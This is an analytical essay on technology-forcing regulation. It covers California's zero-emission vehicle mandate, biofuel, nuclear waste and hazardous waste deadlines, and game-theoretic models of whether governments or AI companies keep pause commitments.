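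In 2012 the board adopted a new programme and expected zero-emission cars and plug-in hybrids to reach about 15 percent of sales by 2025. According to *California*, a history of the programme by TransportPolicy.net, the state also aimed for a total of 1.5 million zero-emission vehicles by 2025. California reached that total in 2023, when electric cars and plug-in hybrids made up about a quarter of new sales, exceeding the regulator's expectations for the first time.

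The board responded in August 2022 with the toughest version yet, though this time, unlike in 1990, carmakers already knew how to build the cars. Zero-emission cars and plug-in hybrids would have to make up 35 percent of new sales in the 2026 model year, 68 percent in 2030 and 100 percent in 2035, according to the California Air Resources Board's *California moves to accelerate to 100% new zero-emission vehicle sales by 2035*.

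### How much did the rule achieve?

The rule led companies to do research. In January 1991, less than four months after the board adopted it, the three big American carmakers formed the US Advanced Battery Consortium, and the Department of Energy agreed to pay half the cost of its work. Anderman and colleagues estimate that leading developers worldwide invested more than $500 million in electric-car batteries in the second half of the 1990s. A study of American patents, *The electric vehicle patent data as indicators of technological development*, found that carmakers formed links with competitors and with inventors outside the industry, which they did not normally do when developing a car.

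In *Business strategies of incumbents in the market for electric vehicles*, Wesseling, Niesten and colleagues (2014) compared the world's fifteen largest carmakers, six of which had to meet the full requirement. They combined data on patents, prototypes and partnerships to estimate how prepared each company was to make electric cars. In the 1990s the regulated companies became significantly better prepared than the others, but they did not sell significantly more electric cars. They lost interest after the board relaxed the rule in 1996.

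This is good evidence, though not proof, that the rule affected research more than sales. The six regulated companies sold the most cars in California, so they may have differed from the rest in other ways. A company may also apply for patents because of a policy elsewhere. Sierzchula and Nemet (2015), in *Using patents and prototypes for preliminary evaluation of technology-forcing policies*, studied 21 carmakers and found that patents can help evaluate such a rule if researchers look at the industry worldwide.

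A carmaker that could find a good battery still had a business reason for caution. Eisler (2021), in *Public Policy, Industrial Innovation, and the Zero-Emission Vehicle*, points out that batteries wore out sooner than electric motors, which favoured battery makers. General Motors and Toyota looked for ways to manage this risk while using technology from a small firm, the Ovonic Battery Company.

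The main argument against giving the rule much credit is that the decisive battery improvements came from elsewhere. Sony began selling lithium-ion batteries in 1991, and for years most of the demand came from makers of camcorders, phones and laptops. Tesla built the Roadster's battery from thousands of small cells of the type used in laptops. From about 2009 the Chinese government subsidised electric cars heavily, and Chinese factories then cut costs by making batteries on an enormous scale. Wesseling, Niesten and colleagues also attribute part of the fall in battery costs to other sectors, and describe carmakers' renewed interest after 2007 as a response to market opportunities, not to a strict rule.

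This argument is right about the batteries, because phone and laptop makers would have wanted lighter ones whatever California did. Drachand's staff had correctly expected the electronics industry to help, but they expected the progress about a decade too early.

California's rule helped Tesla and influenced China's policy, so the argument is weaker when it treats them as separate from the rule. Tesla sold only electric cars, so it had surplus credits that other carmakers needed. Capital & Main, a California news site, reported that Tesla had earned more than $500 million since 2009 from selling credits, many of them to Fiat Chrysler. This was a substantial subsidy from competitors to a young company that was losing money. China later adopted a credit system that drew on California's. *California's Electric Car Culture* (Legal Planet, 2024) also argues that the state's rules helped create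 a market for companies like Tesla, and notes that California still accounted for a third of new electric car sales in the United States.

Nobody has separated these effects precisely. Legal Planet's *How Much Credit Can California Take for the Electric Vehicle Revolution* (2023) reports that the state auditor criticised the board in 2021 for not doing enough to measure what each of its transport programmes achieved. Most plausibly, the rule kept research on electric cars going while they made no commercial sense, and later helped the company that made them desirable. It probably brought the electric car forward by some years, but it did not produce the cheap battery that everything else depended on.

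The 1990 rule also had unplanned benefits. Anderman and colleagues had "little doubt" that work on electric-car batteries directly helped the makers of hybrids, who could afford batteries sooner because hybrids need much smaller ones. *Study of the Secondary Benefits of the ZEV Mandate* (Burke, Kurani and Kenney, 2000) lists new economic activity in California and lower emissions elsewhere among the side effects.

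Petrol cars improved the most. In 1990 regulators and carmakers had widely believed that petrol cars could not become much cleaner, which was much of the case for requiring electric ones. The partial credits then rewarded companies for making petrol cars that released almost no smog-forming pollution and came with a warranty that addressed Drachand's original worry about ageing. *Learning from California's Zero-Emission Vehicle Program* (Bedsworth and Taylor, 2007) concludes that the programme helped bring thousands of extremely clean cars onto the roads and improved the air, though not by the means its creators had intended. The compromise succeeded in reducing smog but did much less about carbon dioxide, which later became the main reason for the rule.

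### Why governments weakened rules for cars that already existed

In 2025 and 2026, several governments withdrew or relaxed targets that carmakers knew how to meet.

| Place | Target for new cars | Change |
|---|---|---|
| California | 35 percent zero-emission or plug-in hybrid in 2026, 100 percent in 2035 | Congress revoked the state's permission to enforce it (June 2025) |
| United Kingdom | 80 percent zero-emission in 2030, 100 percent in 2035 | Government kept the percentages but added ways to comply and cut the fine from £15,000 to £12,000 per car (announced April 2025) |
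| Canada | 20 percent zero-emission or plug-in hybrid in 2026, 100 percent in 2035 | Government suspended the 2026 target (September 2025), then announced that it would repeal the mandate (February 2026) |
| European Union | 100 percent cut in carbon dioxide from exhausts by 2035 | Commission proposed a 90 percent cut, with carmakers offsetting the rest (December 2025) |

The immediate problem was demand. The electric share of California's car sales had grown quickly for several years, but it stayed at about a quarter in 2023 and 2024. It needed to rise by 40 percent in two years to reach the 2026 target. Several other states had adopted California's targets, but their electric shares were much lower, so carmakers faced a bigger gap there.

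A carmaker can close such a gap by selling more electric cars or fewer petrol ones. If it sells 20,000 electric cars and 80,000 petrol cars, its electric share is 20 percent. To reach 35 percent without selling more electric cars or using credits, it would have to cut its petrol sales to about 37,000. It would lose more than half its petrol sales because too few customers chose electric cars, even though its engineers had done everything the rule required.

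A carmaker can instead lower the price of its electric cars, but only if it has low costs or generous subsidies. Chinese companies had low costs, and about half of the new cars sold in China in 2025 were electric or plug-in hybrid. The United States and Canada had put tariffs of 100 percent on Chinese electric cars to protect their own industries, which kept the cheapest electric cars from their buyers. Canada agreed in January 2026 to let in a limited number at a much lower rate. European carmakers also argued that customers were switching more slowly than regulators had assumed when they set the targets, and governments worried about factory jobs.

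The United States, by contrast, cut subsidies for zero-emission cars. UC Davis (2025) lists the end of federal tax credits for buyers and the suspension of a federal programme for charging stations among California's obstacles. The state had set its percentages when it could expect both kinds of help. The federal government withdrew them within months of attacking the rule, so by the end of 2025 the target would have been harder to meet even if it had stayed in force.

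Wesseling, Farla and Hekkert (2015), in *Exploring car manufacturers' responses to technology-forcing regulation*, found that carmakers had combined lobbying with innovation since 1990 and had become more supportive over time. But General Motors, Toyota and others lobbied Congress for relief in 2025, according to Shepardson (2026), in *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules to Congress*. The two findings are compatible, because a carmaker can want to sell electric cars without wanting a regulator to decide how many.

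Congress could block California's 2022 rule without showing that its target was infeasible. The rule needed a waiver from the EPA, which the agency granted in December 2024. After the change of president, the EPA sent the waiver to Congress as if it were a new federal regulation. Under the Congressional Review Act, the Senate can vote to repeal a recent regulation by a simple majority, without the 60 votes that most bills need. Congress's own auditors had advised that waivers were not regulations, but Congress repealed this one anyway, and President Trump signed the resolution on 12 June 2025.

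California sued the same day, and the lawsuit was still pending in September 2026. The California Air Resources Board's *Zero-emission Vehicle Regulation* calls the federal action illegal, and Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to keep working towards cleaner vehicles.

A year later, the agency used the same method again and sent Congress four more waivers, including one from 2009. According to Guillén (2026), in *EPA sends more California waivers to the GOP buzzsaw*, carmakers would have faced no federal or state limits on greenhouse gases from exhausts if Congress had repealed them all. On 2 September, federal judge Beryl Howell issued a preliminary order blocking the attempt. She accused the agency of "gamesmanship" and wrote that it could not reclassify the waivers as rules for Congress while ignoring the consequences.

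Howell's order protects the older waivers for now but does not restore the 2035 target. California can still pay for chargers and offer incentives to buyers. UC Davis recommended improvements to the state's charging network and advised reinstating the requirements for carmakers "when politically feasible".

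## What do laws do when the technology arrives late or never?

When the technology for cleaner cars was late, Congress and California postponed or rewrote their requirements. Other American rules have handled the same problem in four different ways. A 2007 fuel law lowers its requirement to the amount the regulator expects producers to supply. Federal regulators licensed nuclear reactors because they expected a permanent disposal site for the waste, while California banned new reactors until one existed. A 1984 hazardous waste law would have banned dumping untreated waste if the regulator had not set treatment standards by a fixed date. Only the hazardous waste law's requirement was met on time, which the regulator could do by writing rules, without any new technology.

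### Lower the requirement: fuel from grass and farm waste

Most American biofuel is ethanol made from corn. In 2007 Congress required refiners to also sell cellulosic biofuel, which is made from material such as switchgrass and farm waste and causes lower greenhouse gas emissions. Nobody was making it on a commercial scale at the time, but the law required 100 million gallons in 2010, rising to 16 billion in 2022.

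Congress also decided what would happen if producers fell short. By 30 November each year, the EPA had to forecast the next year's production, based on an estimate from the government's energy statisticians. If the forecast was below the amount in the law, the EPA had to lower the requirement to the forecast amount and offer refiners waiver credits, which they could buy instead of the fuel.

| Year | Set by Congress (million gallons) | Required after the EPA's waiver | Produced or used |
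|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 100 | 6.5 | 0 |
| 2011 | 250 | 6.6 | 0 |
| 2012 | 500 | 10.45 | Almost none |
| 2013 | 1,000 | 0.83 | Less than 1 |
| 2014 | 1,750 | 33 | About 33 |
| 2020 | 10,500 | 510 | About 510 |
| 2021 | 13,500 | 560 | About 560 |

The EPA set the final requirements for 2014, 2020 and 2021 after each year had ended, when it knew how much fuel refiners had used. Its *Final Volume Standards for 2020, 2021, and 2022* (2022), for example, came out in June 2022. The close match in those years therefore does not mean that the EPA had become good at forecasting.

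The EPA's early forecasts were much too high. For 2011 it predicted 6.6 million gallons, and producers made none. For 2012 it predicted 8.65 million gallons (10.45 million ethanol-equivalent gallons), while the government's statisticians predicted 6.9 million. The statisticians assumed that a new plant would run at a quarter of its capacity in its first year, while the EPA relied more on the start dates that plant owners expected.

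The EPA also acknowledged that it had aims besides accuracy. It wanted to balance the uncertainty against "the objective of promoting growth in the industry", and it worried that a low figure would depress the market for the fuel. The worry was reasonable, because a pessimistic forecast can put off investors. California's battery panels had run the same risk.

The American Petroleum Institute, which represents oil companies, sued. In *American Petroleum Institute v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2013), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the EPA's forecast because it "did not take neutral aim at accuracy". The EPA could disagree with the statisticians, and it could use producers' own plans if it treated them with caution, but it could not deliberately prefer overestimating to underestimating. EPA's *Renewable Fuel Annual Standards* now lists no cellulosic requirement for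 2011 or 2012.

Judge Stephen Williams, who wrote the opinion, summarised the EPA's policy as "Do a good job, cellulosic fuel producers. If you fail, we'll fine your customers." He distinguished it from the technology-forcing rules that the court had upheld, which put pressure on an industry with the skills to solve the problem. The EPA was instead pressing refiners, who could do little to help the producers succeed.

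The ruling protected refiners from paying for other companies' failures, but it also meant that the requirement would fall whenever the industry fell behind. Because the EPA has to make a neutral forecast, the law mostly guarantees producers a market for what they were going to make anyway. That guarantee helps a company whose process nearly works much more than one that still has a serious technical problem.

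The court did let the EPA keep its wider requirement for advanced biofuels, a category that includes cellulosic fuel. The agency thought imported sugarcane ethanol and biodiesel could fill the gap of 490 million gallons in 2012. Refiners therefore still had to buy cleaner fuel, even though cellulosic fuel, the kind Congress most wanted, was unavailable.

Cellulosic volumes grew after 2013, mainly because the EPA broadened what counted. In 2014 it began to treat vehicle fuel made from landfill gas as cellulosic, and this kind of gas has supplied most of the total since. It has real climate benefits, but capturing gas from landfills was not the technology Congress had hoped to create. Even with this gas included, the requirement for 2022 was 630 million gallons, about 4 percent of the original 16 billion.

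The shortfall had causes besides technical difficulty. *The Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS)* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) lists inadequate infrastructure, limited federal help for developing biofuels, and the time the EPA took to approve new fuels for the programme.

Congress set no volumes for years after 2022, so the EPA now chooses them. It has to set the cellulosic requirement at a level it expects will not need a waiver, but it had to waive part of the requirement for both 2024 and 2025 because production fell short again. EPA's *Final Renewable Fuel Standards for 2026 and 2027* (2026) sets the requirement at 1.36 billion gallons for 2026 and 1.43 billion for 2027. The EPA announced both volumes in March 2026, although the law required it to set the first by October 2024 and the second by October 2025.

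### Go ahead and expect a solution: nuclear waste

Nuclear fuel lasts four to six years in a reactor. When workers take it out, it gives off enough radiation to kill someone nearby within minutes, and it stays dangerous for many thousands of years. Experts agree that it is best kept in a repository deep underground. The United States has never built one for fuel from its commercial reactors, so the fuel stays at the power plants, first in pools of water and later, in some cases, in casks of steel and concrete.

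In 1979 the D.C. Circuit told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, to consider whether there was "reasonable assurance" that there would be somewhere else to put the spent fuel by the time the plants' licences expired and, if not, whether the fuel could safely stay where it was. The NRC responded with a general finding, called the Waste Confidence Decision, that it could rely on whenever it licensed a reactor. It then revised the finding as the planned permanent repository failed to open.

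| Year of finding | When the NRC expected a repository | How long fuel could safely stay at a plant after its licence ended |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 2007–2009 | At least 30 years |
| 1990 | By 2025 | At least 30 years |
| 2010 | "When necessary" | At least 60 years |
| 2014 | No date in the rule | Indefinitely, if people keep maintaining the storage |

In the six years from 1984 to 1990, the NRC pushed its expected date back by at least 16 years. A regulator that kept revising its forecast at that rate would never reach the date. In 2010 the NRC avoided this problem by no longer giving a date.

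Politics caused much of the delay. The NRC had concluded in 1984 that burying the waste safely was technically feasible. Congress later chose a site at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, and the federal government was supposed to start collecting fuel from power plants in 1998. After about twenty years of work, the Department of Energy decided to withdraw its application for a licence to build the repository. By 2012 the government had no prospective site.

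Four states, a Native American community beside a nuclear plant, and several environmental groups challenged the 2010 finding. The NRC replied that overcoming political obstacles was not its job, and that federal law still required a repository programme. In *New York v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2012), the D.C. Circuit expressed "considerable skepticism" that anyone could build a repository, but did not decide the case on that ground.

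The court based its decision on what the NRC had failed to study. Federal environmental law requires an agency to consider both how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, unless the chance is so small that it is effectively zero. Even with "reasonable assurance" of a repository, the chance of never having one was much higher than that, yet the NRC had not examined what would happen in that case. The court observed that the NRC apparently had "no long-term plan other than hoping for a geologic repository".

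The judges found similar gaps in the NRC's case for leaving fuel at the plants for another 30 years. The agency had pointed out that past leaks from the storage pools had done negligible near-term harm to health. But that was weak evidence about future leaks, because the earlier ones might have been harmless through luck or the features of a particular site. The NRC had also concluded that a pool fire was very unlikely, but it had not examined how bad one would be.

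The NRC then stopped licensing decisions that relied on the finding, according to NRC's *Waste Confidence*. The halt lasted about two years. In 2014 the agency adopted a new rule, based on a study that considered the possibility that nobody would ever build a repository. Midpage, a legal research service, summarises the study's main assumptions: plants would empty their pools within 60 years, somebody would replace the dry casks every 100 years, and institutions capable of looking after the waste would last for ever. States and environmental groups sued again, but the D.C. Circuit (2016) upheld the rule, noting that such a dispute had reached it at least twice before.

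The litigation made the NRC more honest about its assumptions, but it did not produce a repository or permanently stop reactor licensing. The agency had once justified new waste by predicting that a permanent solution would arrive, and it now predicted that temporary storage would be good enough if none did. Storage has worked reasonably well so far, so the new prediction is easier to defend for the next few decades, but it is much harder to defend over thousands of years because no human institution has lasted that long.

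By December 2026, the date the NRC had predicted in 1990 had also passed without a repository. Taxpayers have paid for much of the delay, because courts have ordered the federal government to pay plant owners billions of dollars in damages for failing to collect the fuel. Communities near the plants still have waste that they expected to be gone decades ago. Reactor operators have mostly been able to keep their plants running.

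### Stop until a solution exists: California's reactor ban

In 1976 California's legislature responded to the same lack of a repository by banning new nuclear plants until the California Energy Commission found that there was an approved and demonstrated way to dispose of their most dangerous waste. A separate provision required federal approval of a technology for reprocessing spent fuel.

Pacific Gas & Electric, a power company, challenged California's ban on new reactors. Federal law reserves decisions about nuclear safety for the federal government, so a state cannot ban reactors on the grounds that they are dangerous. In 1983 the US Supreme Court upheld the ban as an economic decision, which states are allowed to make. Without a way to dispose of nuclear waste, nobody could tell how much a new reactor would cost.

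The condition for lifting the ban has never been met. According to the California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' *AB 2647* (2026), the Energy Commission has never found that a disposal technology has been demonstrated or approved. The NRC has not made such a finding either.

Four large reactors opened in California after 1976, two at San Onofre and two at Diablo Canyon. The ban exempted them because they were already under way. Nobody has built a new reactor in the state since. Rancho Seco, an older plant, closed in 1989 after a public vote, and San Onofre closed in 2013. Only Diablo Canyon still operates, supplying just under 9 percent of the electricity generated in California. It is due to close by 2030, five years later than the state had planned.

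The ban is probably only partly responsible for this. In states without a ban, power companies also cancelled many planned reactors in the late 1970s and 1980s, because costs had risen and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. California might have built few reactors even without the ban. The ban is more likely to matter now that companies and governments are interested in nuclear power again.

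That interest has led to several attempts to weaken the ban. Legislators tried to repeal it as early as 2008, and bills to change it failed in 2024 and January 2026. In February 2026, Assemblymember Lisa Calderon introduced a bill to exempt newer reactor designs. Nuclear News' *California bill looks to craft advanced nuclear exception to moratorium* (2026) said the bill would effectively end the ban. Bloomberg Government's *California Reconsiders Nuclear Amid AI Power Supply Crunch* (2026) attributed the pressure to AI's electricity demands and the state's difficulty meeting its climate goals.

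Before Governor Gavin Newsom signed Calderon's bill in September, legislators turned it into a study of whether new nuclear plants could help the state meet its 2045 target for carbon-free electricity. The ban is still in force after fifty years.

The new law explicitly lets state agencies evaluate nuclear power, which was itself a change. Calderon complained that the agencies had acknowledged in 2021 that nuclear power met California's definition of clean energy, but had left it out of their models because of the ban. A long halt can therefore keep officials from learning about the halted technology, which makes it harder for them to judge whether the halt is still worthwhile.

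The ban failed to get a repository built. Only the federal government could provide one, and one state going without new reactors gave it little reason to hurry. The ban did succeed in avoiding more waste with nowhere to put it. Its supporters can also point out that the economic argument from 1983 still applies, since nobody yet knows what permanent disposal will cost.

### Ban it automatically if the regulator is late: hazardous waste

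The 1984 law put its deadline on the regulator. Congress had told the EPA in 1976 to write rules for hazardous waste within 18 months. The agency missed that deadline, environmentalists sued, and the rules came out in stages between 1980 and 1982 under a court order. In *An Overview of RCRA*, Hill (1991), a lawyer at the agency, writes that the Reagan administration then delayed further rules, that senior EPA officials became embroiled in a scandal over mismanagement and political favouritism, and that Congress no longer trusted the agency to set its own priorities.

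Congress wrote the consequences of delay into the Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments of November 1984. The law set dates after which companies could no longer put untreated hazardous waste in or on the ground. The EPA could set treatment standards for each kind of waste, and companies could then bury waste that met them. If the EPA set no standard in time, the ban would take effect anyway, under provisions that lawyers called "hammers".

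The largest group of wastes was split into three parts, with the most hazardous and plentiful first. For the first two parts, a missed deadline brought only a "soft hammer". Companies could still use landfills and waste ponds that met stricter construction standards if they certified that they had looked for treatment and found no practical alternative. The "hard hammer" would replace this on 8 May 1990. It would ban any waste on the schedule that still had no treatment standard from all land disposal, unless a company could show that nothing hazardous would escape for as long as the waste remained dangerous. Companies that injected waste into deep wells could show this by modeling its movement over 10,000 years.

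| Wastes | Deadline in the law | When the EPA issued its rule |
|---|---|---|
| Solvents and dioxins | 8 November 1986 | 7 November 1986 |
| Liquids containing cyanides or certain metals, and some other wastes | 8 July 1987 | 8 July 1987 |
| First third of the schedule | 8 August 1988 | 8 August 1988 |
| Second third | 8 June 1989 | 8 June 1989 |
| Everything left on the schedule | 8 May 1990 | 8 May 1990 |

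The EPA issued every rule on the deadline or the day before, although it had needed a court order to finish its previous set. Some of the rules were incomplete. In 1987 the EPA set no treatment standards for the cyanides and metals, so the limits that Congress had written into the law took effect. It also left some wastes from the first two thirds under the soft hammer. EPA's *Land Disposal Restrictions for Third Third Scheduled Wastes* (1990) dealt with these as well and completed the schedule on the day of the final deadline.

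The EPA gave every company three extra months to comply, because treatment plants with spare capacity could not take on new customers immediately. Where the country had too few plants, the law allowed an extension of up to two years. A company could also get its own one-year extension, renewable once, if it had signed a binding contract to provide the missing capacity. EPA (1990) expected the programme to take full effect in May 1992 and estimated that the final rule would cost $350 million to $440 million a year.

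These extensions were narrower than the ones carmakers got. They gave companies time to build treatment plants but did not weaken the treatment standard. During a national extension, any landfill or pond that received the waste had to meet the stricter construction standards.

The hammer probably worked because it changed who benefited from delay. A company that dislikes a planned regulation usually gains time by arguing with the regulator about the details. Under the 1984 law, delay could have left the same company with waste it was not allowed to bury at all, so even if it wanted a lenient standard, it badly needed the EPA to finish one.

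The same law also gave the EPA six months to decide on restrictions for any hazardous waste it newly identified after 1984, but Congress attached no automatic ban to this deadline. In March 1990 the agency greatly expanded its definition of toxic waste, so treatment standards were due that September. EPA's *Land Disposal Restrictions Phase II* (1994) set the standards for the newly covered organic chemicals in September 1994, four years late.

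The EPA met its deadlines when missing them would trigger a ban, and missed a deadline by years when it would not. The comparison is imperfect because the wastes were different. The EPA may also have neglected the new wastes because it was rushing to finish the others, in which case the threat of a ban may have changed which work the agency did first without increasing how much it did overall.

Standards finished on time could also be flawed. Industry and environmental groups challenged the 1990 rule, and in 1992 the D.C. Circuit rejected parts of it, including provisions that let companies dilute some wastes instead of treating them properly.

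The EPA also had a much easier task than the makers of cellulosic fuel. It based its standards on the best technology already demonstrated, such as incineration. It had to choose a method for each of several hundred wastes and decide how clean the result should be, which was tedious and contentious but did not require a discovery. If no treatment had existed for some waste, the hammer would have banned its disposal without making a treatment any more likely to appear on time.

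### Who pays for the wait

None of these default rules produced a major invention by its deadline. They determined who bore the consequences while the technology was missing, and those companies often could not supply it. Refiners could not make cellulosic fuel plants work, and Californian power companies could not open a federal repository. Companies covered by the hazardous waste law were in a better position because they could give the EPA data and pay for treatment plants.

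The defaults also differ in how easily governments can reverse them. California can lift its ban whenever its legislators choose, and the EPA can raise the biofuel requirement if production improves. But nobody can undo the creation of nuclear waste, so the NRC's approach became harder to abandon as each year of operation added to a stockpile that could reach 150,000 metric tons by 2050. Publishing an AI model's weights is also irreversible.

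The hammer is the closest of the four rules to OpenAI's instruction to halt at the Critical level, because both penalize the failure to write a standard. But Congress imposed the hammer on the EPA and the waste industry, whereas OpenAI imposed the halt on itself and could lift it.

| Default rule | Case | Who bore the cost | Did the technology come? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the requirement | Cellulosic biofuel, 2007 law | The public, which got far less of the cleaner fuel, and refiners when forecasts were too high | Only a little of the intended fuel, with landfill gas making up most of the total |
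| Go ahead and expect a solution | Federal licensing of reactors | Taxpayers, communities near the plants and future generations | No, there is still no repository |
| Stop until a solution exists | California's reactor ban, 1976 | Power companies and customers who might have benefited from new reactors | No, and the ban still stands |
| Ban automatically if the regulator is late | Hazardous waste, 1984 law | Companies that produced the waste, and probably their customers | The standards came by May 1990, based on treatment methods that already existed |

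## When does a deadline lead companies to invent what they lack?

A deadline is most likely to produce a missing technique when research has a good chance of succeeding in time and companies expect to suffer if they don't have it. The second condition is hard to meet because companies can foresee that punishing them for failed research won't bring the technique any sooner, so they have reason to doubt the threat. An AI company that promises to pause has a worse version of this problem, because it would be punishing itself while its rivals carried on.

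### Why governments back down

Economists call this problem time inconsistency, meaning that the best plan to announce in advance is not the best thing to do when the time comes. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a government that wants nobody to build houses on a flood plain. If people knew the government would never build dams and levees there, sensible people would live elsewhere. But once the houses exist, the government's best choice is to protect them. People know this, so they build the houses, and army engineers then build the dams.

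Patents pose the same problem. Once a product exists, the public would gain if anyone could copy it, but a government that cancelled patents for this reason would get fewer inventions in future. Kydland and Prescott stress that even a government that considers every future effect of a decision can do badly, because people acted earlier on what they expected it to decide, and it can no longer change what they did.

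Yao (1988), in *Strategic responses to automobile emissions control*, modelled carmakers facing a regulator that could not commit to an emissions standard. Puller (2006), in *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards*, summarises Yao's finding that an industry that decides jointly how much to invest will invest too little if the regulator does not know how much it could invent. Such a regulator cannot easily tell whether companies tried and failed or held back.

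Gersbach and Glazer (1999), in *Markets and regulatory hold-up problems*, describe companies that deliberately avoid the investments that would make a rule affordable, because if none of them invests, the government has to drop the rule. A tax on emissions may not prevent this, but tradeable permits can, even if companies never trade any. The intuition is that when every other company has invested, one that has not can buy permits, so its failure to invest gives the government no reason to relent.

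### A worked example

Suppose a company needs a new technique by a certain date. Spending $2 billion on research raises the chance of having it in time from 20 percent to 80 percent, and using it costs another $3 billion. The government threatens to shut the company down if it doesn't have the technique by the deadline. A shutdown would cost the company $10 billion, and the company thinks the government will carry out the threat with probability q.

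| | Research | Using the technique | Shutdown | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With research | 2 | 80% × 3 = 2.4 | 20% × 10q = 2q | 4.4 + 2q |
| Without research | 0 | 20% × 3 = 0.6 | 80% × 10q = 8q | 0.6 + 8q |

The two costs are equal when q, the probability that the government acts, is about 0.63. If the company thinks the probability is lower, it will save its money and hope the government doesn't act.

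The company will do the research if the size of the penalty multiplied by its probability exceeds about 6.3. A guaranteed fine of 7 would lead to research, while a 50% chance of a shutdown costing 10 would not. This is a reason to prefer a moderate penalty that a government would impose over a severe one that it wouldn't. The figures are illustrative, and a weaker threat would be enough if research cost much less relative to the penalty.

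On the government's side, suppose a shutdown costs society 12, with 10 falling on the company and 2 on workers and customers. Letting the company carry on without the technique does harm worth 10. If the company believes the threat and does the research, the expected cost to society is 6.8: 2 for research, 2.4 for using the technique and 2.4 for the one-in-five chance of a shutdown. If it does no research and the government lets it carry on, the expected cost is 8.6.

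Society is better off if the government commits itself to a shutdown. But if research has failed by the deadline, the government would lose 12 by shutting down and 10 by relenting, so it relents. The company foresees this, concludes that q is zero and does no research.

Kleit (1988), in *Enforcing Time Inconsistent Government Regulations*, points out that carmakers did eventually install emission controls, although this reasoning implies that no government could ever force an industry to invent anything. Kleit's explanation is that different parts of a government have different interests. The agency that enforces a rule answers to a committee of legislators who wanted the rule and can cut the agency's budget, so it prefers to enforce the rule even when this is bad for the country. A president who cares about the whole economy might want to grant relief, but may be too busy or too weak to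 overrule the agency. Companies do not know whether the president will step in, so they have to take the threat of enforcement seriously.

In Kleit's model, companies choose how much to invest, not just whether to. Suppose improvements cost twice as much at the last minute. Kleit's formula implies that, in the last round, a company that expects a 50% chance of relief still makes three-quarters of the ideal early investment, while a company that is certain of relief makes none.

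Granting relief also has a drawback for the government, because it shows companies that the president can overrule the agency, and they then make no early investment in the next round. A president who wants them to keep investing may therefore refuse relief if they have already done most of the work. If they have done very little, enforcing the rule is so expensive that the president grants relief and accepts the loss of credibility.

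In Kleit's example, carmakers asked for relief from federal fuel economy standards in 1984 and 1985, and the government granted it only as the model years began. By then the companies had no time to develop anything, and without relief they would have had to change the mix of cars they sold. But keeping companies guessing also has drawbacks. Equitable Growth notes that in the 1970s some companies wanted the government to settle the rules, because uncertainty could be a greater threat than regulation.

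### Companies that want a strict rule

In Yao's model, carmakers act together, but real companies compete. In Puller's model, the regulator announces a standard, sees what companies invent, and then revises the standard. A company that finds a cheaper way to comply may then face a stricter standard, which discourages it from looking for one. But if the stricter standard would cost its rivals more to meet, the company may welcome it.

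DuPont invested more than $400 million in substitutes for chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which damage the ozone layer, and supported an international agreement to phase out CFCs. Smaller manufacturers had little to replace CFCs with. Whirlpool designed more efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for stricter efficiency rules. The oil company Unocal showed California's regulator that cleaner petrol was feasible but did not mention that it had applied for a patent. It later won the right to collect 5.75 cents a gallon from refiners that infringed the patent.

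In one of Puller's simulations, a regulator that could not commit to a standard got more innovation than one that could. This happened when one company's compliance-cost parameter was roughly two to three times the other's. When the gap was very large, the regulator preferred not to regulate. Puller warns that the results are sensitive to the assumptions, so they show that competition can help but not how often.

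A single leader may not be enough either. Wang, Cho and Scheller-Wolf (2016), in *Green Technology Development and Adoption*, start from the observation that agencies often consider how many companies can already meet a stricter standard before adopting it. Companies that can't yet meet the standard can therefore protect one another from it by not catching up. Judge Leventhal had the same worry in 1973, when Ford seemed to be ahead of General Motors.

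An AI developer with better safeguards than its rivals has a reason to support a law requiring them. Its rivals will suspect its motives, perhaps rightly, but the law could still be justified, just as CFCs were harmful regardless of why DuPont supported limits on them.

### When a company threatens itself

Suppose the company in the example has no government to fear, but has promised to pause if it does not have the technique. In this case pausing costs 15, because the company loses 5 in business to rivals on top of the original loss. The company decides for itself whether to pause, so it will compare the cost of pausing with the cost of breaking its promise.

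If breaking the promise costs 4, the company knows from the start that it will break it. Its expected cost is 5.2 with research and 3.8 without, so it does no research. If breaking the promise costs 7, its expected cost is 5.8 with research and 6.2 without, so it does the research. But if the research fails, the company will still break the promise, because breaking it costs 7 and keeping it costs 15.

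A pause commitment can produce a safeguard even if the company would never pause. This can happen if the company would do the research to avoid the embarrassment of breaking its promise, but would not pause to avoid it. Something like this may have happened with Anthropic's ASL-3. The company worked hard to have its classifiers ready, but we can't tell from that whether it would have paused if they had been late.

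A government can shut down every company that lacks a safeguard, but when one company pauses on its own, its rivals keep building. That gives the company a respectable reason to break its promise.

Something else has to penalize a company for breaking its promise, and employees could do that by leaving. In November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to resign after the board dismissed Sam Altman, and he was chief executive again within days. This shows that staff can change a company's decision, but in this case they were defending its leader, not a safety commitment. Many employees also own shares, which would lose value during a long pause in development.

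A company could try to imitate Kleit's agency by giving an internal office a strong interest in enforcing the promise. This would work only if the company's leaders could not easily overrule the office. At Anthropic and OpenAI, leaders normally make the final decision.

Customers could refuse to buy from a company that breaks its safety commitment, but they would lose access to better models if the company paused to keep it. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) models the relationship between an AI vendor and a business that uses its product. In the model, a business monitors its vendor less when switching is hard, and the vendor can satisfy the purchasing requirements while doing too little to reduce harm. Independent audit rights and easier switching would give customers more power, but neither would make them want a pause.

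Damage to a company's reputation depends on outsiders finding out what it did and agreeing that it was wrong. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) observes that when Anthropic revised its policy in May 2025, "no external body could object, demand justification, or impose consequences". Critics did object, but Anthropic did not have to answer them. A company also has less to lose once its reputation is damaged. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, so outsiders will probably expect less of its next one.

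Law is the strongest substitute because it can bind rivals too, but the penalty has to be large enough. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is tiny next to the cost of pausing a leading model. The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed much harsher penalties, according to Fortune (2023). A system that crossed a legal red line would come off the market immediately, and its developer would pay 10 percent of annual revenue. Russell thought this would give companies "a huge incentive" to design systems that stayed within the rules.

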